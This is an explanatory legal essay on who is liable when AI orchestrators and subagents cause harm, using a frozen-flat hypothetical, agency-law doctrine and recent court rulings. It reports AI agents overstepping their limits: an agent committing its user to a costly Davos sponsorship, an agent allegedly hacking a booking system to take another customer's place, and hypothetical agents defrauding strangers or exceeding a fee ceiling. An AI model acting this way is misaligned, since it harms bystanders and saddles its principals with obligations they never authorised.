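# Legal liability for harm caused through orchestrating AI agents

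## How an instruction becomes a harm, and who can be sued for it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and to act through tools with little human direction. It can search the web, run code, send messages, pay bills or change a machine's settings. An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task into parts and instructs other AI agents, its subagents, to do them. When a subagent injures someone or ruins their property, a court has to decide which person or company must pay.

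The rules courts have for harm caused through AI agents are mostly old. Judges developed them for cases about employers and employees, careless drivers and makers of faulty goods. They belong to tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm, and partly to agency law, which deals with people who act on behalf of others. Lawyers call such a person an agent, which causes a good deal of confusion because calling an AI system an agent does not make it one in the legal sense.

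Opinions differ on how well existing law fits these harms. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a team of English lawyers, published a legal statement on unintended AI harms in July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Its central conclusion, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, is that English law can generally deal with such harms without a new regime for AI. Anita Srinivasan argues in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the frameworks now being developed assume one AI system with a known developer and a human who authorised it to act, and that orchestrators don't fit this assumption. Both views can be right, because a legal system may have a rule for every such harm and still leave the injured person unable to prove which company broke it.

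### From a goal to an action

In an orchestrated task, a person states a goal, perhaps with a budget or a deadline, and waits. A lead agent (the orchestrator) then decides how to approach the task, according to *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for engineers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It may do some of the work itself and send the rest to subagents. Each subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), returns a condensed result and stops. The orchestrator combines the results into a final output. To review new code, for example, it might send one subagent to look for security holes and another to check the tests, then merge their reports. Anthropic recommends this arrangement as the starting point for most uses of several AI agents.

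In this design, subagents share information only through the orchestrator, and Anthropic warns that critical details are often "lost or summarized away" after several handoffs. This matters for liability because the subagent that acts may never receive a fact that somebody supplied at the start or that another subagent found along the way.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) writes that when a person delegates a task to an AI agent, the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email still reads the draft and decides whether to send it, but someone who asks an AI agent to book the cheapest flight may hear nothing more until the ticket is paid for. Yao illustrates how this can go wrong with a case from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings,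 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to look for a way in but not to agree to a sponsorship, and presumably nobody at the company that built the agent had foreseen that deal either.

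Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a human overseer may communicate only with the orchestrator, the AI agent at the head of the system, which then communicates with its subagents without human involvement. This makes the subagents harder for the human to monitor or control.

Subagents may also come from other companies. In April 2025, Google released a common standard for this called Agent2Agent (A2A), which *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains. A vendor publishes an "agent card", a small file at a fixed web address that lists what its AI agent can do and how to reach it. An orchestrator that has never dealt with the vendor can read the card, send a task and receive progress updates, including requests for more input. The orchestrator cannot see the subagent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. A separate standard,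 the Model Context Protocol, covers the simpler case of an AI agent using a tool, such as a database or a payment service. A subagent that takes work through A2A will often call tools of its own.

By April 2026, companies in several industries were using the A2A protocol in production, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains that the protocol appeals to businesses because they can mix AI agents from different providers without building a custom connection between each pair.

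This convenience makes it harder for an injured person to trace who is responsible. Srinivasan describes a chain in which Company X's AI agent hands work to Company Y's, which in turn calls on Company Z's. No human chose that combination. The deployer, meaning the person or company that uses the orchestrator for its own purposes, may not know which AI agents took part, and the exchanges between them often leave no log. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed in Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), speaks of one task spread over thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided anything.

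### The frozen flat

In a hypothetical case, a firm manages a block of rented flats. In winter, one of its employees instructs an orchestrator to cut the building's heating costs. The orchestrator wrongly classes a tenant's flat as empty and directs a building-control subagent, another company's product, to turn off the heat there, which it does. A frost sets in and the pipes burst. The tenant's losses total $100,000, of which $60,000 is for belongings and $40,000 is for an injury.

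Each step looks ordinary by itself. Lower heating bills are a lawful aim, and an unoccupied flat is a sensible place to save. The subagent did what the instruction required, and no person decided to turn off that tenant's heat.

Unlike Heyneman, who could at least have limited what he asked for, the tenant had no part in setting the AI agents to work. A smaller incident of this kind has already come up in Australia. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a user there wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. The AI agent he sent to get one allegedly broke into the reservation software and took the place away from a customer who had booked. Neither the tenant nor that customer could do anything to protect themselves.

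### The possible defendants

Five parties might have to answer for the tenant's loss.

| Party | Its part in the task | In the heating case |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Puts the orchestrator to work for its own purposes | The firm that manages the building |
| Individual user | Gives the instruction | The firm's employee |
| Orchestrator's developer | Builds the orchestrator, on its own model or another company's | The company whose software classed the flat as empty |
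| Subagent's developer | Builds the AI agent that carries out a part of the task | The company behind the building-control subagent |
| Tool provider | Supplies a service through which the AI agents get information or act | Perhaps the supplier of the occupancy records |

One party can fill two of these roles. A landlord who runs an orchestrator alone, for a single house, is both deployer and user. There can also be more parties. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a supply chain in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). The chain runs from the firms that collect training data, through the developer of the model and the company that builds the model into a product, to the final user. Each step may involve a separate company, and those companies may be in different countries.

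The party closest to the harm often has the least control over how the software works. The Law Commission gives the example of a hospital that uses an AI diagnostic system. The hospital can switch the system off at any moment but had little control over its design, while a company that prepared the data had a large influence on the design but has no contact with patients. The building manager is in much the same position as the hospital. It could have told the orchestrator to leave the heating alone in every flat, but it could not have rewritten the software that misclassified one of them. The Law Commission considers it unclear at present what duties each company in such a chain owes to the person at the end of it.

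No AI system appears in the table, because no AI system is currently a legal person. A legal person is a human being or other entity that can own property, make contracts, owe obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name. Legal systems have given this status to companies and, the Law Commission notes, to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Some scholars have proposed giving it to AI systems. Defendants have tried to present an AI system as an entity separate from themselves, but Gabison and Xian report that these attempts failed and expect later ones to fail too.

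A claim is worth bringing only against someone who can pay it. Even if a court held the orchestrator itself liable, the tenant would collect no money, because the orchestrator has no bank account, insurance policy or property that a bailiff could seize.

In at least one state, it has also become harder for a company to do the reverse and blame the software. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. As Yao observes, the statute leaves open how to divide responsibility between those who use an AI system and those who build it.

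### What the tenant would have to prove

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to a person or property. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case, so the details vary between states. The usual remedy is compensatory damages, a sum meant to make up for the injured person's loss, which in the heating case would be $100,000.

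The most common tort is negligence, which is harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A claimant has to prove duty, breach, damage and causation.

The claimant must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. This is seldom hard for physical harm because, according to an essay in Lawfare, the general duty of reasonable care does not come from contract, and a company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. The tenant may have a lease with the landlord and has almost certainly never heard of the subagent's developer, but that alone does not defeat a claim against the developer.

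Breach means the defendant took less care than it owed. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road. In the building manager's case, the parties would dispute what a careful firm does before and after it hands control of its heating to an orchestrator.

The damage must be of a kind the law recognises. Personal injury and ruined property plainly qualify, and they make up all of the tenant's loss. Courts are much more reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue. A shop that lost only a day's trade when the heating failed would have a weaker case than the tenant, however careless the manager had been.

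Causation is the most difficult issue in claims involving AI agents. The tenant must show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's breach, and that the two are closely enough connected. Typically, a defendant is liable only for harm that it could reasonably anticipate. If nobody can find out why the orchestrator classed the flat as empty, it is hard to prove that more careful testing by its developer would have prevented the mistake. The Law Commission recognises this difficulty and also expects defendants to argue that an AI system's unpredicted output was an intervening cause, an event that breaks the chain between their conduct and the harm.

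The Commission applies the second half of the test, foreseeability, to a household robot that has passed extensive testing and meets every standard. The robot injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The makers would say that they could not have foreseen the injury. That argument is difficult to make, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be. It is enough to foresee that a machine moving around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant somehow. The claim may still fail at the earlier step, because makers who took all reasonable precautions have not breached their duty. Lawyers use the term "liability gap" for a case in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system did. The Commission does not assume that every gap needs filling, since plenty of harm that people do to each other also goes uncompensated.

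Under strict liability, unlike negligence, the claimant need not show that the defendant was careless. The standard example is product liability, under which the commercial seller of a defective product pays for the injuries that the defect causes. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. For the robot's makers, the choice between negligence and strict liability could decide the case, as long as a court was willing to call what happened a defect. Axios reports that a core dispute in this field is whether companies should be strictly liable for harm that their AI agents cause, or liable only when they failed to take reasonable precautions.

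Under vicarious liability, a defendant may also have to pay for a wrong that someone else committed. If an employee on company business carelessly crashes a company car, the employer is liable to the person in the other vehicle, even if it chose and trained the driver with perfect care. The employer's liability is strict, but the employee must have committed a wrong while acting within the scope of the job. If the building manager had sent a human caretaker to turn off the heat, and the caretaker had carelessly picked the wrong flat, the tenant's claim against the manager would be routine.

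When an orchestrator replaces the caretaker, very little about the claim is routine. Can the manager be vicariously liable when software made the mistake and no employee did anything wrong? If so, does that liability extend beyond the orchestrator to a subagent that another company built and that the manager may never have heard of? Was the manager itself careless in giving such a loose instruction or in failing to check the result, and were the developers careless in what they put on the market? Is an orchestrator a product, and if so, which product was defective when the subagent did exactly what the orchestrator instructed? Since some torts require intent, would it matter if the logs showed that the orchestrator had recorded that the tenant was there and turned off the heat anyway?

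If several companies each contributed to the loss, from which of them can the tenant collect the $100,000? How can the tenant prove what passed between two AI agents that belong to strangers? Should legislatures replace the fault rules with stricter ones? And did the orchestrator have any authority to turn off the heat, given that the manager asked only for lower costs? Even if the manager must pay for what the orchestrator did, the manager may not have authorized it.

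## Vicarious liability: when the deployer answers for what the AI did

If a caretaker had turned off the tenant's heat by mistake, the tenant's lawyer would begin with respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), the usual name for an employer's vicarious liability for its employees.

The tenant would have to show that the caretaker was the manager's employee, that the caretaker committed a wrong, and that the wrong was committed in the course of the job. If an orchestrator did the caretaker's work, the connection to the job would usually be easy to show. Employment and wrongdoing would be harder, because under the law so far, only persons can be employees or commit wrongs.

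### The rule for human employees

The usual starting point in the United States is the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and scholars. Restatements are not binding, but courts often follow them. Section 1.01 defines agency as the relationship that arises when a principal agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person consents. Lawyers, brokers and most employees fit the definition.

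Under section 7.07, a principal answers for a legal agent's careless acts only if the agent is also an employee, which means that the principal "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of the work. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay on AI hiring software, cites a federal appeals court that considered a "minimal level of control" enough for agency but thought employment required a far more intrusive right to direct the work.

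This is why independent contractors are an exception. A landlord who hires a plumber with her own van, tools and customers can tell her which pipe to mend but not how to mend it, and is generally not liable if she carelessly floods the flat below. Courts depart from this rule for some dangerous work and for certain duties that the law doesn't allow anyone to hand over. Calling someone an independent contractor in the contract does not settle the matter, and, as Chang stresses, an employer keeps its right of control even if it never uses it.

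The wrong must also fall within the scope of employment. According to a casebook on H2O, a platform for free legal textbooks, the Restatement's test is met if the employer assigned the act or had control over it, and the employee was not pursuing an independent course that served no purpose of the employer. Some states go further. In California, according to Justia's *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment*, some courts also ask whether the employer could reasonably have foreseen the misconduct, and an employee who acted mainly for personal benefit may still have been within that scope.

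### Why a ban does not protect the employer

An employer can be liable for an employee's act even if it had forbidden that act. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company had given its drivers a card telling them not to race or obstruct other omnibuses. One driver pulled across the road to block a rival anyway, and the rival's owner sued for the damage. The company cited the card in its defence, but a majority of the judges held it liable because it paid the man to drive an omnibus in competition with others, and he had been doing that job, though in a way it had forbidden.

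The reason is that people on the road can't read the card. If the card were a defence, every company would print one, keep the profits of aggressive driving and leave the injured to sue drivers who had no money. But the company is liable only for the kind of work the employee was hired to do. In *Beard v London General Omnibus Company* (1900), the same company escaped liability after a conductor, whose job was to collect fares, drove the omnibus himself and injured someone.

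A deployer that writes "never turn off the heat in an occupied flat" into its orchestrator's instructions has forbidden the act in advance, as the omnibus company did with its card. If respondeat superior applies to orchestrators at all, that instruction won't shield the deployer from liability, although it may matter a great deal to whether the orchestrator had authority to act. The Australian whose AI agent allegedly hacked a booking system presumably never asked it to do so, but the alleged hack was a way of getting the place in the fitness class, which was the agent's whole task.

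Some acts would fall outside the doctrine. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines an AI agent that a user sends to buy party supplies. Along the way, it starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds him. Because the fraud has nothing to do with the shopping, Ramakrishnan thinks that treating it as part of the job would be a highly strained reading of the doctrine. Such cases may be more common with software than with people. An employee who acts outside the job usually has a motive that a court can recognise, such as money or a grudge. An orchestrator may pursue an intermediate goal that no one at the firm would connect with the instruction, and a court would then have to decide whether that goal still served the firm.

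### A program is not a person

These rules assume that a human is acting. Powell explains in an article on autonomous systems that only a person can be a principal or an agent, and that the Restatement treats computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. An AI orchestrator can therefore be neither, however much discretion it has. According to the Restatement's commentary, a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if neither the designer nor the user foresaw it.

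The instrument view is less strict than it sounds. If a van's brakes fail and it hits a pedestrian, the owner is not automatically liable. The pedestrian has to show that the owner neglected the brakes or that the maker sold a defective van. On this reading, the tenant would have to rely on negligence or product liability rather than vicarious liability.

There are two ways round this. A court can treat what the AI did as the deployer's own act, so that if the orchestrator sends the command to turn off the heat, the manager is treated as having sent it. The court then doesn't need to decide whether software can be an employee. But how much the court would attribute to the manager remains open. If it attributes only the act, the tenant must still show that a human at the firm was careless. If it also attributes the orchestrator's judgement, it would ask whether a manager who turned off the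 heat on the same information would have been careless. The result would then be very close to vicarious liability.

The other way is to extend vicarious liability by analogy. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Anat Lior (2020) treats the AI system as the agent and the person or company behind it as the principal, in the position of an employer. Under this approach, the deployer is liable whenever the software does something that would be a tort if a human employee had done it.

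*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) also draws on agency law, mainly to identify what can go wrong when people delegate to AI agents. An AI agent may have information that its user lacks, it has discretion over how to reach a goal, and its loyalty is uncertain. Human agents pose the same problems, but Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

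One common justification for respondeat superior is that employers can select, train and discipline their staff, so liability gives them a reason to do it well. A building manager can't motivate an orchestrator with a bonus, but can restrict its tools, require approval before any heating is turned off, or stop using the product. These controls may be enough to justify the rule, but they are cruder than the ones an employer has over a caretaker. The developer usually controls how the orchestrator makes decisions.

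### What courts have done

Courts have mostly taken the first approach. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the site, passengers could not claim it after travel, and the airline refused to pay. The airline suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

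The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers careless statements on which someone reasonably relies. The tribunal found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Nobody treated the chatbot as an employee. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, so the case is better evidence of how a judge might react to a "the software did it" defence than of what the law is.

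On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany rejected much the same defence. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's case note, recounts how a beauty clinic's chatbot told visitors that the clinic's two managing directors, "Dr Rick" and "Dr Nick", were specialists in aesthetic medicine, when they were doctors without specialist qualifications. The clinic argued that the AI operated largely autonomously. The court held that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own conduct and that an AI system was not a "third party". It based this on whether the clinic was responsible for the tool and could influence it sufficiently, which the clinic could do by giving the chatbot instructions and filtering its answers by keyword. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Hamm and Canadian cases together as a sign that judges will treat a chatbot's statements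 like any other content on a company's site.

The better-known German ruling, LG München I (2026), was issued by a Munich regional court on 28 May 2026 and concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone searched for a certain publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated firms. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the first source listed did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

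Google argued that it was only passing on what other people had written, as a search engine does, and was therefore liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. But the court treated the overview as Google's own statement, because Google had chosen to introduce the AI and only Google had influence over its algorithms. The court was also concerned that if Google were not responsible, the publisher might have nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the false claims.

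Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees rulings in Frankfurt and Hamburg pointing the same way and concludes that a company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system says. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the case law. The Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle and dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling, and the Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

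The German rulings are of limited use to the tenant. The publisher and the clinic's opponent both wanted an injunction, an order to stop, but an order forbidding the manager to freeze the flat again would do little for the tenant. The Munich court also noted that its order did not depend on fault, whereas a claim for damages under the general tort provision of the German Civil Code requires intent or negligence. The rulings therefore help to settle whose act it was, but not whether anyone was careless.

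They also involved one company and one system. Google both built the AI and offered it to the public, so the Munich court did not have to choose between developer and deployer. In the heating case, the manager introduced the orchestrator, but another company controls its algorithms. The Hamm test probably still applies to the manager, which could instruct the orchestrator much as the clinic could instruct its chatbot. The test fits the subagent poorly, because the manager influences the subagent only through whatever the orchestrator tells it.

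*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, comes closest to using agency law itself. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. The federal ban on employment discrimination covers "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that employers had made Workday their agent by handing it part of their hiring.

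In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whatever their purpose, proceed on the agency theory. On the facts alleged, the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which went beyond mechanically applying the employers' criteria. The judge also saw no distinction in the discrimination statutes between delegating a function to an automated agent and delegating it to a human.

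That observation supports the analogy with human employees, but the legal agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company, so the problem of personhood doesn't arise. Mobley also wants the agent to pay, under a statute that applies to agents directly, whereas the tenant wants the principal to pay for what its agent did, under respondeat superior.

The argument over control is more useful to the tenant. Employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules, which suggests that Workday is an independent contractor. Chang replies that employers can still end the contract, switch off features, audit the results and overrule individual decisions, and that they have delegated only the moment-to-moment screening. That may well be enough control for agency, but it is less clearly enough for employment. Chang accepts that Mobley doesn't need to prove employment, but a tenant relying on section 7.07 would have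 to.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join the age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 the judge also let claims under California's employment discrimination statute go ahead. On 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse class actions on behalf of potentially millions of applicants. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and argues that a court would have to judge agency job by job, because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. The hearing is set for 9 March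 2027.

### Can software be careless?

Even if a court accepted the analogy and put the orchestrator in the caretaker's place, it would still need a wrong for which the manager could be held liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that negligence could supply one. His article is mainly about the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most AI agents run, but much of the argument also applies to deployers.

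Ramakrishnan accepts that it is sometimes plausible to call a model negligent because it weighed a risk badly. An orchestrator's log might record that the flat's electricity meter had barely moved for a week, that the tenant could be away, and that the saving justified turning off the heat. A court could evaluate that reasoning much as it would evaluate a caretaker's explanation. But a model may also produce an answer with no intelligible deliberation behind it. Ramakrishnan thinks that asking whether the model was negligent in such a case is difficult in practice at best and conceptually incoherent at worst.

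In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) argue that the law should hold AI systems to an objective standard of conduct, as it already does with actors whose state of mind it can't or needn't examine. They would place the responsibility on the people and companies that build and use these systems. In their view, nobody should get a lower standard of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

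This seems right as an answer to the worry about deliberation, because negligence does not depend on what the defendant was thinking. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. When it did, he argued that he had acted on his best judgement, but the court held him to what a prudent person would have done. By the same standard, a court can call it careless to turn off the heat in an occupied flat during a frost without a theory of what the orchestrator was thinking.

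Ramakrishnan also worries about what baseline to use when judging whether an AI system was careful. One proposal is to compare error rates, so that a diagnostic model is negligent if it makes more mistakes than competent doctors do. Ramakrishnan points out that this becomes circular once most competent doctors use the same model, because the model can't do worse than a standard it sets. General-purpose systems may also have no sensible comparison group. In one of his examples, an AI assistant that runs a smart home malfunctions and the house burns down. Should a court compare the assistant with human housekeepers, with other assistants built on the same model, or with whole multi-agent systems?

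The circularity is less troubling outside medicine. Professional custom largely sets the legal standard for doctors, but elsewhere a court can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios, even though most of their competitors lacked them too. If every building manager used the same orchestrator and it regularly let occupied flats freeze, a court could likewise find them all careless.

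Whether a tenant has a claim can depend on whether courts compare error rates or judge the single act. Suppose human caretakers wrongly turn off the heat in one of every 2,000 occupied flats they check, and the orchestrator does so in one of every 10,000. Judged by error rate, the orchestrator does better than the caretakers, so it isn't negligent and the tenant gets nothing. But a caretaker who turns off the heat in the wrong flat without knocking is negligent on that occasion, even with an excellent record. If courts judge the orchestrator's act the same way, the tenant has a claim. Ayres and Balkin's principle seems to favour that approach, since otherwise the manager would lower the standard for each tenant by replacing the caretaker with the orchestrator. The drawback is that a deployer could have to pay for a larger share of mistakes when it uses a safer system.

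Orchestration raises a further problem that an objective standard does not solve, because the relevant information may be spread over several systems. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user tells one chatbot things that suggest she is suicidal. A week later she asks a second chatbot from the same developer about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The first chatbot might count as negligent if it had given that answer. The second lacked the earlier information, so the developer is less exposed to vicarious liability, even though it could have connected the two conversations. Treating all the models as a single agent would solve the problem in this case, but Ramakrishnan finds that strained and sees no good reason why liability should depend on how a company packages its models.

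This division is normal in a system with an orchestrator and subagents. One subagent may find an email from the tenant that never reaches the subagent controlling the heating. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should ask whether the company behaved reasonably, regardless of what can be said about its models. But when a single deployer runs the subagents inside its own system, treating the whole system as one actor seems less strained than he suggests, because the manager assigned one task and expected one result.

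### An employee with no money and no duties

An orchestrator's lack of assets does not prevent vicarious liability. Many human employees could not pay $100,000 either, and one purpose of the doctrine is to give the injured person a defendant who can.

The AI agent's lack of legal duties is more awkward. An employer is liable for a tort that its employee committed, but an AI agent owes no duty of care and so cannot breach one. Lior's approach therefore depends on how a court would have ruled had the software been a person. This is a legal fiction, and the common law uses many of them, but a judge who wants to follow existing doctrine has good reason to hesitate over this one because no legislature has asked for it.

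Ramakrishnan nonetheless concedes that vicarious liability could fill what he calls remedial black holes, the gaps left because the ordinary duty of care does not cover some harms. Suppose a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and it does so by defrauding a stranger. The developer may have been careless in testing the model, but the stranger lost only money, and negligence law usually gives no remedy for purely financial loss. If the developer were liable for the model's "fraud" as an employer is for an employee's, the stranger could recover.

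He would still prefer to close the gap by widening the duty of care, because vicarious liability reaches only someone who can plausibly count as the principal. That excludes a firm that botched the model's safety tests or a supplier that provided bad training data. In the heating case, the black hole does not affect the tenant, whose losses are physical. Vicarious liability for carelessness would not help the neighbouring shop that lost a day's trade, because a careless human caretaker would usually not have owed the shop compensation either.

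### Who pays for the frozen flat

If a court treats the orchestrator's decision as the manager's own, then in law the manager turned off the heat in an occupied flat during a frost, and the tenant can argue that a careful manager would have telephoned or knocked first. If the court treats the orchestrator like an employee, the tenant can make the same argument about a careful caretaker. The orchestrator was carrying out its task of cutting the heating bill, so its decision was clearly connected to the work, and a prohibition in its instructions would not change that. Under either approach, the tenant has a good chance of recovering the full $100,000 from the manager. The claim is much harder if the court treats the orchestrator as something like a faulty thermostat, because the tenant then needs evidence that a person at the firm was careless.

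The reason for the mistake could still defeat the claim. Suppose an outside supplier's normally reliable occupancy records listed the flat as vacant. A caretaker who relied on them might have acted reasonably, in which case there would be no wrong, under either approach, for which the manager could be liable. In a similar case Ramakrishnan discusses, a model wrongly tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer gave it a bad database. He thinks it absurd that the model's reasonable trust in the database should excuse the developer. His argument is persuasive when the same company supplied both the model and the database. When the records came from an outside supplier, the tenant is in the same position as with a human caretaker, and the natural defendant is the supplier.

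The subagent that turned off the heat adds little to the claim against the manager. It followed an instruction that looked ordinary on the information it had, so by an objective standard it probably did nothing wrong. It is also another company's product, and the manager has no more say over how it works than over how a plumber mends a pipe. Even if the subagent had been careless, for example by ignoring a temperature sensor in the flat, the exception for independent contractors would probably protect the manager, unless the orchestrator's choice of that subagent counts as an appointment on the manager's behalf.

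## Subagency: when one agent appoints another

People who act for others often delegate part of the work. A travel agent books through a local firm abroad, and a solicitor sends a colleague to a hearing. The rules on such delegation are the part of agency law that most closely matches an orchestrator instructing a subagent.

The main US rule is section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement. A legal subagent is a person whom a legal agent appoints to do something the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, and may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. Actual authority is power that an agent reasonably believes the principal has given it. Apparent authority is power that an outsider reasonably believes the agent has, because of something the principal said or did.

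### A chain of people

Suppose the owner of a block of flats hires a managing agent, who engages a heating contractor. The contractor decides when to run the boilers, orders fuel on the owner's account and follows the managing agent's instructions, which makes her a legal subagent. An engineer who only came to mend a boiler probably would not be one.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the law treats each link in a chain of human agents as a relationship between principal and agent. Under section 3.15, the contractor is an agent of both the managing agent and the owner. She therefore owes loyalty to the owner, whom she may never have met, and may not take a secret commission from a fuel supplier. If she carelessly orders fuel at twice the market price, the owner may have to pay the supplier, because she had authority to order. The owner can then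 claim the excess from the managing agent, even if the managing agent chose her with care, and the managing agent can claim it from her.

This responsibility is owed to the principal and does not automatically extend to outsiders. Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, enacted in 1872, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent "is not responsible to third persons" for what the subagent does. A tenant harmed by the contractor's carelessness can sue the contractor. To sue the owner, the tenant needs a separate basis in tort law, usually vicarious liability, which has a stricter test of control. Subagency therefore matters mostly after the tenant's lawsuit, when the parties in the chain decide who reimburses whom.

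Not everyone an agent appoints is a subagent. If the managing agent hires a caretaker in the owner's name and the owner pays the wages, the caretaker works for the owner directly, and lawyers call the caretaker and the managing agent co-agents. The managing agent must choose the caretaker carefully but is not liable for the caretaker's later mistakes.

India's Contract Act of 1872, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats as a codification of common-law agency, gives the example of a client who tells his solicitor to sell an estate by auction and to employ an auctioneer for the purpose. The auctioneer whom the solicitor names is the client's own agent for the sale, because the solicitor undertook only to find someone to conduct it.

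A court could apply the same test to instructions given to an orchestrator. "Find us a company to run the heating" resembles the client's instruction. If the orchestrator then opens an account in the manager's name, the provider deals directly with the manager, and the orchestrator has done little more than introduce them. "Cut the heating costs" delegates the whole job, and anything the orchestrator passes on is part of that job. The employee in the heating case asked only for lower costs, so the arrangement looks like subagency, except that software takes the managing agent's place.

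### Software in the middle

A program cannot be a legal agent even when it is only an intermediary, as Kleinberger (2011) notes in a textbook on agency law. In a chain of agents, this leaves no one in the intermediary's place to answer to the principal. A human managing agent accepts duties to the owner and usually has money or insurance to meet a claim. If the manager in the heating case compensates the tenant, it cannot seek reimbursement from the subagent's appointer, because that was a program the manager itself was running.

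*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the law has to place the missing duty on someone else, such as the deployer.

The gap is less visible when the software is at the end of the chain. Gabison and Xian analyse *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They describe a chain from the client, Roberto Mata, to his law firm, to the lawyers and then to ChatGPT, which they call the firm's subagent. The judge punished the lawyers and the firm. OpenAI, which provides ChatGPT, bore no responsibility, because the lawyers had the duty to give the court accurate information. The lawyers could have looked up every case before filing, but in an orchestrated chain the nearest human may be several links above the act and may see nothing before it happens.

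*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between AI agents, gives an example with a longer chain of agents. An orchestrator has a mandate to book freight below a fee ceiling. It passes the search to a broker's AI agent, which passes the booking to a carrier's AI agent, which reserves a port slot at fees above the ceiling. The reservation is practically irreversible and the payment goes through. It is unsettled whether the carrier's agent, the broker's agent or the orchestrator is responsible for the breach. Human intermediaries would at least know whom to sue next, because each would have its own principal and its own agent.

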